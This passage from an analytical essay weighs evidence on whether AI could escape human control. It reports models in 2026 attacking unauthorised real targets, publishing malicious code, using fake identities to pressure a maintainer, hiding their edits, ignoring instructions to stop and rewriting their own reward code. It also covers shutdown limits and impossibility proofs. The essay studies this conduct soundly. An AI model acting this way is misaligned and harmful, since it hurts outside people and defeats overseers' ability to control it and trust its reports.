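The mathematics is sound, but it is weak evidence of how trained AI systems will behave. It applies to machines that act optimally in a finite environment whose rules they know completely, and no real system does that in the outside world. "Most reward functions" also means most of the possible ways to assign rewards. Developers choose theirs on purpose, so what holds for most possible reward functions may not hold for the ones they choose. In the example, a developer could give the highest reward to switching off.

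A system trained with rewards also may not try to maximise them. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned rewards in the past, so the result might be a set of habits, more like Grace's house-tidying robot. "Power" in the theorems also includes harmless things, such as a warehouse robot keeping its battery charged.

The theorems weaken the idea that a machine without a survival drive would have no reason to keep itself running, but they don't prove that AI will try to take control. Few optimal machines do best by switching themselves off, and developers have to produce those deliberately. People have to examine real systems to find out whether training succeeds in this.

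### The evidence up to mid-2025

Uuk and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to assess the experimental evidence. They collected 19 studies of eight properties that writers on the subject consider important for a power-seeking AI to escape control. Because some studies covered more than one property, there were 25 assessments in all.

| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
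| Agency | Planning, acting and using tools independently | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that fitted the training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a badly specified reward | 2 | Weakly plausible |
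| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Three of them separately rated each study on three kinds of validity and settled disagreements by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated each kind "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A study with any "insufficient" rating counted as speculative evidence. Otherwise, depending on the study's findings, the property was classed as weakly plausible or implausible if most ratings were "proceed with caution", and as highly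 plausible or implausible if most were "reasonable".

The overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues stress that it isn't a probability. No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity. One experiment put 16 leading models in situations where they were about to be shut down, and some acted to prevent it. But in that scenario a model could keep its goal only by acting harmfully, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given.

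In another experiment, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote the program that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training didn't eliminate it. The experiment is evidence that training can produce this kind of behaviour unintentionally, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training would do so, because the conditions were artificial.

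The most reassuring results concerned situational awareness. Only one study was rigorous enough to support a verdict of "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", and it found that models failed tests of situational awareness. Two weaker studies also found evidence against it, and two weak ones found evidence for it. A model may seem to know that it is taking a test when it has only seen the questions in training. Situational awareness is the only property whose verdict could change direction depending on how strictly the studies are rated. Stricter ratings would make it highly implausible, and more generous ones would make it weakly plausible.

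Stricter ratings would also lower most of the other properties to "speculative", though strategic deception would stay "weakly plausible". More generous ratings would make agency and strategic deception "highly plausible". The evidence for danger may look stronger than it is, because Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, and striking results attract more attention.

Better experiments may not settle the matter. Uuk and colleagues note that realistic tests for the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. It would be irresponsible, for example, to let a model try to escape onto the real internet just to see whether it can. This limits the evidence that a system would never try to escape as much as it limits the evidence that the system is dangerous.

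The assessment is also out of date. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies until August 2025 and covered models released up to the middle of that year. Models have become much more capable since then, and in the summer of 2026 some of them did things on the real internet that researchers had previously seen mostly in artificial tests.

### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI called its models' break-in at Hugging Face an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations, two of which hadn't noticed (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). OpenAI's models reached the internet by exploiting an unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's already had access because of a mistake in the test.

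All the Anthropic models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve finding a piece of secret information on a target computer. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic first said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. After further investigation, it withdrew this explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

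The three cases differed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, partly because the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real. This may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

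Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that everything was simulated, despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't. Clearer evidence had little effect on what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop.

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

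In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The models were operating under unusual conditions, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that usually block cyberattacks. Nobody had specifically told them not to use the internet in this way or not to manipulate people. A mistake in the instructions also made some runs look impossible to complete legitimately, although Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when it had everything it needed. A defender of the claim could fairly say that the models hadn't broken any limits, because people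 had failed to set them.

### Replaying the attack

AISI tested this defence by replaying the incident with simulated tools, so the models could not affect the real world. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, describe stopping the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of its work so far, saying that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the internet was real. They let the model continue and, separately, asked it what it thought of the attack.

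With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside its task, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Those three runs are the clearest evidence that a model may break a limit it has been told about. The evidence is imperfect because the instruction was in the model's summary of its own work, where other passages contradicted it, whereas a user would normally give it directly. Even so, the failure to set limits can't explain all of the behaviour.

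Other models showed the same inconsistency. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would hurt real people. The result depends somewhat on which question the models were asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in three models, all made by Anthropic.

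Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer wasn't real. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, although the model came out in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured carrying on with the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its tasks, but they had too little information about the training to confirm this.

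These results complicate the earlier evidence against situational awareness. Mythos 5 was wrong about where it was and whom it was attacking, so in one sense it lacked situational awareness, and this made it more dangerous. Newer models are often right about where they are, which creates a different problem.

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. In each, a model had a cybersecurity task and a record of failed attempts, and could attack somebody unconnected with the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target.

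| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The two zeros are less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm an attack would do, so it might attack if that were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reasons. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising a test.

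GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it thought the targets were real. But the attacks still went beyond its instructions, and a July case involving Mythos 5 showed that a model can be wrongly sure it is in a simulation.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Opus 5's rate was 1% in AISI's scenarios and about 30% in Anthropic's, so neither figure reliably predicts how often it would misbehave elsewhere.

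### Other developers and other tasks

Cybersecurity exercises may be an unusually poor test of restraint because they involve instructing models to break into systems. Anthropic has also reported milder versions of the same behaviour outside these exercises. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview used its access to running programs to search for users' login details.

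The problem extends beyond Anthropic and OpenAI. Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google, including one in which a Google model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. The claim that AI systems can be relied on never to act against human control covers every developer's systems, so one careful laboratory can't make it true.

### How much this says about catastrophe

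Taken literally, the claim that no capable AI system will ever act against human control is already false. Models have deceived people, attacked targets nobody had authorised and, in a few simulated runs, ignored an instruction to stop. The claim could still hold for future systems if developers fix the problem, but the evidence of progress is mixed. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often in AISI's scenarios, while the rate rose from 0% to 7% and then 32% over three successive OpenAI models. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour.

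The claim could also be defended by defining "acting against human control" as only trying to take control of humanity. No model did anything like that. But this defense would need a reason to think that systems that break small limits will always respect large ones, and nobody has found a law or training method that guarantees this.

The evidence is much less useful for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. A 60% rate in scenarios designed to tempt a model doesn't measure the risk in ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found only one more incident as serious as the three it had originally disclosed. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests with the usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic found no sign that the models in these incidents had pursued goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they had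 done. AISI's incident was worse because Mythos 5 disguised its activity and left accounts and instructions that later agents used, but it too was only trying to finish its task.

This partly supports LeCun, since none of the investigations found a model with a drive to survive or dominate for its own sake. It also shows that a model can deceive and attack people without that drive. Grace wouldn't expect a weak pseudo-agent to find strange new routes to its goal, and Mythos 5 found several. But it didn't seek power in general, so it was still far from her example of an imaginary thermostat with a mining empire.

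A lasting loss of human control would require far more ability and access than these models had, and people would have to fail to stop it. People did stop the models in July, but AISI found that in several cases they only narrowly succeeded and depended on somebody being alert. No technical barrier would have reliably held back a more capable agent.

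## Whether people could always step in

Some AI systems have already acted against human control, but the risk of humanity losing control would still be zero if people could stop every such system before it did permanent damage. Several writers expect people to have many chances to stop such systems. Some computer scientists also hope to prove systems safe before anyone runs them.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

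Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a rogue AI couldn't wipe out humanity without first passing several points where people could stop it. They begin with the ways one species has driven another extinct: competing for resources, hunting and over-consumption, and changing the environment.

AI doesn't currently compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and raw materials. Before a machine could do without them, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centre construction and cable laying. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time because robots are improving more slowly than software. An AI can't hunt people unless it controls weapons of mass destruction, which governments would have to make autonomous. It also can't do much to the climate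 unless people keep expanding its infrastructure, since "data centers do not build themselves". People could notice each of these steps and refuse to take it.

This makes sudden extinction in the next few years much less plausible, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a superintelligent AI "not an impossibility" and argue only that it shouldn't be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

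A checkpoint where people could step in is useful only if they do step in. Companies want to automate factories to save money, and generals may want autonomous weapons because a rival has them. Richards and colleagues write that if governments are building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, people should do everything they can to stop them. That is good advice, but it isn't evidence that people will follow it.

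An AI could also persuade people to take these steps for it. Richards and colleagues suggest countering this with training and software, which organisations already use against phishing (fake messages designed to steal passwords and money). But phishing still works after decades of such training.

They also expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity, because it would depend on people much as people depend on plants for oxygen. That dependence might keep people alive without giving them any more say in decisions than plants have now. Humanity could lose the ability to choose its future without an AI getting near the last checkpoint before extinction.

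The history of extinctions is also less reassuring than Richards and colleagues intend. They point out that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. They conclude that superior intelligence doesn't decide which species survives. But the plants did this without a plan, so a technology might also do enormous damage without being intelligent enough to alarm anyone.

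### Reprogramming and regulation

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy, argued in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2025 that fears of all-powerful AI rest on unexamined assumptions. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, where he works, Mueller found that computer scientists disagree about what AGI is, yet many assume that more computing power will eventually make machines autonomous. They also overlook what a machine would need in the physical world, such as robots it could control and a power supply it could maintain. There is also no single AI to regulate or fear. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration can oversee AI in medicine, while copyright law covers the collection of training data.

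Mueller accepts that machines sometimes do the wrong thing. In one boat-racing game, an AI learned to go round in circles because that earned more points than winning the race. He blames the badly designed reward and says computer scientists can reprogram a machine that misbehaves. A post by the Internet Governance Project, a research group Mueller helped to found, says machines "have an on-off switch." It adds that the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines showed that physical autonomy is the hardest part, and that programs are no closer to making the materials they need than they were in 1950.

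Mueller is right that the definitions are loose and that no machine can yet build and power its own successors. But a program can spread without building any computers, as worms already do.

Reprogramming was an easy remedy in the boat race because anyone watching could see the problem, and nobody got hurt in the meantime. Developers of modern AI usually have to retrain the model and hope that the new behaviour lasts. It didn't last in the three successive OpenAI models whose attack rate rose in AISI's scenarios. Mueller himself compares misaligned AI to regulated industries, where clever people find ways to follow the rules and still do bad things. It's a good comparison, but regulators can take years to close a loophole, and the industry may resist.

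*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) reviews the tacit assumptions behind existential risk from AI. It calls for researchers to focus less on the worst conceivable outcome and more on how people embed AI in society. Studying this would be a better guide to whether anyone could step in, because what a model can do differs greatly between a hospital, an army and a video game. This approach could raise or lower the estimate of the risk.

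### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have time to correct mistakes because society adopts new technology slowly. Narayanan's slides of the same title separate the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the products that use it, their early adoption and society's later adaptation. An AI model may improve in months, but a hospital or bank then has to buy a product, reorganise its work and satisfy its regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge throughout, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

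Slow adoption would make many kinds of accident easier to contain, because a fault found in ten hospitals could be fixed before it reached ten thousand. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they haven't tried to quantify probabilities. They also don't claim that AI will stop improving at the level they describe, and they write "We do not know" about what comes after it. A claim that the risk is exactly zero would have to cover that later period too.

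In a follow-up essay in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their argument about speed concerns AI's effect on jobs. It doesn't apply to attackers, who can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI. Against misuse they recommend resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that safety doesn't depend on a single chokepoint. These defences have yet to be built, and Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have so far been reluctant to invest in them, which they partly blame on "sclerosis in the federal government".

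Human control can also be hard to verify from outside. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and several colleagues noticed that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't clearly said whether people had approved, restarted or fixed anything along the way. They still considered the project further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

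oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a technology's effects may arrive gradually at first without the technology being continuous with earlier ones. This seems right. A slow start is encouraging, but it gives people more time only if they use that time to prepare.

### What switching off a system requires

All these writers assume that somebody can turn a dangerous system off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a simple off switch may not be enough, because systems can be distributed, people can depend on them, and problems can be hard to detect. The paper treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines. For a shutdown to work, at least four conditions have to hold.

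**People can step in only if somebody notices the problem.** Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into in July hadn't noticed the intrusion. Harm that builds up over years may never look like an emergency.

**Somebody needs the authority and the will to act.** An engineer who sees a problem may need permission from a manager who would lose a contract if the system were shut down. A government can't simply order a shutdown in another country. A dictator who uses AI to stay in power would have the authority to shut it down but wouldn't want to.

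**People have to be able to reach the system.** This is easy if it runs on one computer, and much harder if there are copies in several countries or if it resists being shut down. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy and the developer can't recall it. Turning off one system also doesn't stop somebody else from building another. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck and rival countries can match the leading capabilities within months.

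**Society has to be able to do without the AI system.** If the system balances a country's electricity supply and demand, turning it off could cause a blackout worse than the fault that people were trying to stop.

The first three conditions also have to be met quickly enough:

time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the system < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose people need a week to notice a problem, a day to agree on a shutdown and an hour to carry it out. They will be too late to stop anything that does permanent harm within a week. A faster shutdown would save less than an hour, whereas better monitoring could save days.

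The conditions can also work against each other. A new system is easy to turn off because few people use it, but there may be little evidence that anyone should turn it off yet. By the time the evidence is clear, the system may have spread to places where turning it off is difficult and expensive.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the general worry as a gap between what AI can do at time t and people's capacity to understand, restrain and interrupt it:

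G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

They admit that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can calculate the gap. People may still have enough control while the gap grows, or may already have too little even if it stays constant. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that a better off switch is not reassuring if the system it has to stop is improving faster.

They also give reasons to expect many shutdowns to succeed. An intelligent system still needs resources and coordination to get things done, so intelligence alone doesn't give it power. Each step from the first failure to a permanent loss of control needs its own evidence, and blocking any essential step lowers the risk along that route.

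This is a strong objection to treating high intelligence as proof of coming disaster. But people often give AI systems the power they would otherwise lack, because a system with no access to anything is not much use. AISI, for example, gave its models internet access on purpose. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that people can cause severe harm with systems that have little independence, so limiting independence doesn't prevent all such harm.

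The off switch will probably work in the great majority of cases, as it does with other technology. But the risk is zero only if it works every time, including when the people who control it are asleep, outvoted or opposed to using it.

### Why no test can catch every harmful program

People wouldn't have to react in time if they could test every program beforehand and run only the harmless ones. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no such test can be perfect. A later version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021.

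The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to the program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is "it stops" and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the procedure can't be correct for every program.

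Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a test, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Nobody needs to know whether T stops on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs T on I in complete isolation, where T can't affect anyone. If T ever stops, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
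4. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Apply the test to HaltHarm. If the result is "harmful", T stops. If the result is "harmless", T runs forever.

In symbols:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE ⇔ T stops on I

The test would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the test can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that no strategy could be certain to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and leave it alone otherwise.

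Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to any question about what a program does, including whether it does harm, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Alfonseca and colleagues also apply it to intelligence, which would mean that no test could always tell whether a superintelligence had arrived.

### What the theorem still allows

The theorem rules out a single test that is right about every program, but people can still be right about a particular program. For example, anyone can see that a program that only prints the word "hello" will stop. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argues that powerful AI can't be contained, but also notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs.

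The busy beaver, one of their own examples, shows the difference. It is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 nobody knew the answer even for machines with only five internal states. The record holder wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other machines remained unsolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled those remaining cases and proved that the record can't be beaten, even though no method can settle every case of every size.

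A test can also avoid the theorem by being overcautious. If it approves only the programs it proves harmless, it will never approve a harmful program, but it will block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues require a containment strategy to let harmless programs run, and that requirement makes the task impossible. Someone who cares only about safety could drop it and even block every program, though the system would then be useless.

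Alfonseca and colleagues consider such restrictions impractical for a superintelligence. They write that existing methods for proving programs correct work only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. A machine that could help with epidemics or climate change, they argue, would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They are probably right that this would be very hard, but that is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. They had written it in C, a general-purpose language that can express any computation.

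*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys impossibility theorems and concludes that they "deny 100%-guarantees for security". This is true of a guarantee meant to cover every possible program, but too strong if it means that nobody can guarantee anything about any program. The paper's table lists the proof that AI is uncontrollable as valid only "under degenerate conditions".

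The theorem shows that nobody can reach zero risk by building one perfect checker to judge every AI system that people will ever make. It doesn't show that the risk is above zero, but to reach zero, developers would have to design systems whose safety they can prove.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose doing that. They don't think tests alone can give enough confidence in powerful systems. Experts evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

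Their approach has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against both and produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can examine.

For a self-driving car, the world model describes how the brakes work, how slippery the road can be and how pedestrians may move. The specification requires the car never to hit a pedestrian. The verifier then tries to prove that the car's program meets this requirement in every situation the model allows. The model can allow a range of movements rather than having to predict what each pedestrian will do, and the proof then has to hold for all of them.

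The proof covers only what the model describes. If the model assumes that pedestrians move at no more than three metres per second, the proof doesn't apply to a child riding a scooter at five. Similarly, the seL4 proof originally assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, worked correctly. Such a proof shows that the system will meet its specification if the world behaves as the model allows. The risk can be zero only if the world is certain to behave that way.

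Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the system runs for n steps. If someone has proved the system safe according to the model, then in the real world:

P(safe) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the system has at least a 99.9% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. The guaranteed minimum falls to about 37% over a million steps, which take less than 12 days at one step per second, and to less than 0.01% over ten million. The true chance may be far higher, because an error in the model needn't lead to harm, but the guaranteed minimum reaches 100% only if ε is exactly zero.

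Critics may doubt that anyone can model a world full of people accurately enough for the proof to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both answers are good, but they support guarantees with an openly stated remaining risk rather than a guarantee of zero risk.

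They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, an accurate model of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker may need to understand much less than a defender. A system can also be dangerous without an accurate model of the world. Mythos 5, for example, attacked real targets while insisting they were simulated.

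The specification may be even harder to write than the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. It is far easier to specify that a car must avoid pedestrians than that a society must remain able to reverse its choices. An AI system could satisfy a perfectly specified ban on physical injury while people gradually stopped making any important decisions.

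The verifier may turn out to be the easiest part. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that formal proofs were hard to produce even for relatively simple programs, but hoped that AI would help. That hope now looks much more realistic, because AI systems have since produced computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures. But better proof-writing doesn't show whether the model matches the world.

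*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents keep improving their world models as they work and build a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can check. The agents could then detect and correct departures from their specification. This would help when the world changes, but the models would still have some error. Noticing a mistake after it happens is also too late if the mistake is permanent.

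Guaranteed safe AI could greatly reduce the risk from the systems it covers, and for a narrow system in a controlled setting the remaining risk might be negligible. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions aren't enough unless people adopt them globally. If one developer proves its system safe and a competitor doesn't, people will still have to notice when the competitor's system goes wrong, and be willing and able to stop it.

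## Whether complex technology can escape control without advanced AI

Even if every AI system were provably safe, ordinary technology might still escape the control of the people who run it. The political theorist Langdon Winner traced the history of this worry in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), without suggesting that machines have wills of their own. He argued that a society has to rearrange itself to keep its large technical systems running, and that people gradually adjust their goals to suit the systems. A city that grew up around the car, for instance, needs wide roads and a steady supply of petrol, and its mayor could not easily ban cars because hardly anyone could get to work without one.

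Winner's argument is mainly about how people lose the freedom to change course. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow offered an explanation, missing from Winner's argument, of why a technology that everyone wants to keep running can fail in ways its operators can't stop. The book grew out of his work on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### Accidents that nobody can design out

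On 28 March 1979, the pumps that helped to cool one of the reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the valves in their pipes closed. A relief valve opened to let out pressure and then stuck open, so the reactor began to lose cooling water. A light on the control panel went out when the valve was sent the signal to shut, and the operators took this to mean that it had shut. Thinking that the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

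Each of these faults was small, and the plant had a backup for most of them. Perrow blamed the accident on how they combined. Psych Safety's guide to his book *Normal Accidents* explains that he classed an accident as a system accident, rather than a component failure, if the designers had not anticipated how the faults would interact. He thought two properties make a system prone to such accidents.

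Interactive complexity means parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means the system has no slack, so one part's failure reaches others too fast for people to intervene. A system needs both properties to have what Perrow called a normal accident. The encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* gives the example of two faults that together start a fire and silence the fire alarm. If people have enough time to notice the fire and put it out, the two faults are only a nuisance.

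Perrow sorted technologies and organisations by these two properties. Some of his examples are:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly predictable interactions** | Assembly line | Dam |
| **Many unforeseen interactions** | University | Nuclear power plant |

Engineers can't test a system for every dangerous combination of parts. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these never interact, but nobody can check all of them to find the ones that do. Adding a safety device creates another 100 pairs and 4,950 groups of three. The device may be well worth having, but it can also cause accidents. According to Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped produce the Chernobyl disaster.

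Perrow also thought that no way of organising the staff would solve the problem. In a system such as a nuclear plant, parts interact unpredictably, so operators need the freedom to investigate and improvise. But the parts are also tightly coupled, so there is no time for this and operators have to follow a drill worked out in advance.

By "normal", he meant that such accidents are built into the system, however rare. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. Because the theory allows accidents to be rare, it is hard to test. Thirty years without an accident fit it almost as well as an accident does.

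Better habits might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), small problems had built up there for years, and improvised workarounds had become standard practice. A presidential commission blamed flaws in how the industry and its regulator approached safety. Perrow could reply that some other combination of failures would eventually have caused an accident. But he accepted that better organisation and equipment had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, so people can sometimes move a technology out of the dangerous category.

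### Running out of responses

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, had already given a more general reason why operators lose control. Under his law of requisite variety (1956), a controller needs as many different responses as there are disturbances to deal with.

Suppose the weather can push the temperature of a laboratory anywhere from four degrees too low to four degrees too high, in whole degrees. That makes nine possible disturbances, including no change. The heating system has three settings, which lower the temperature by three degrees, leave it alone or raise it by three degrees. If the weather makes the room four degrees too warm, the best setting leaves it one degree too warm. If the weather makes it two degrees too cold, the best setting again leaves it one degree too warm. Over all nine cases, the room ends up one degree too cold, exactly right or one degree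 too warm:

number of outcomes ≥ disturbances / responses = 9 / 3 = 3

Somebody with three settings can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below three, however skilfully they use them. To keep the temperature exactly right, they would need nine settings, or better insulation so that the weather caused fewer disturbances.

The number of possible disturbances in a complex system grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten parts that can each be working or broken have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. The number of operators and procedures doesn't grow nearly as fast. Distance can also limit control, and Chin and colleagues count insufficient reach as a lack of variety.

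The calculation assumes that the same response has a different result for each disturbance, which isn't always true. Evacuating a building protects people in a fire, a gas leak or a bomb threat, so nobody needs a separate response for each. An emergency shutdown can also work for many disturbances, provided that people can manage without the system they shut down.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation affects operators. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest. Suppose a plant has 1,000 faults a year and automation fixes 990 of them. The operators handle only the 10 it couldn't fix, so they get the hardest cases with little practice. The rest of the time, they have to watch a machine that rarely goes wrong, which people are bad at. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need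 the most investment in training people.

Something similar may be happening in programming. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who said people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". The coder in the title, Alexey Grigorev, had let an AI agent plan and carry out changes to a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to erase the live site, including years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff, and wrote afterwards that he had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

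Automation may still make accidents at a plant rarer overall if the machine fixes the 990 routine faults more reliably than people did, even though people are worse at handling the faults that remain.

### The fragile world hypothesis

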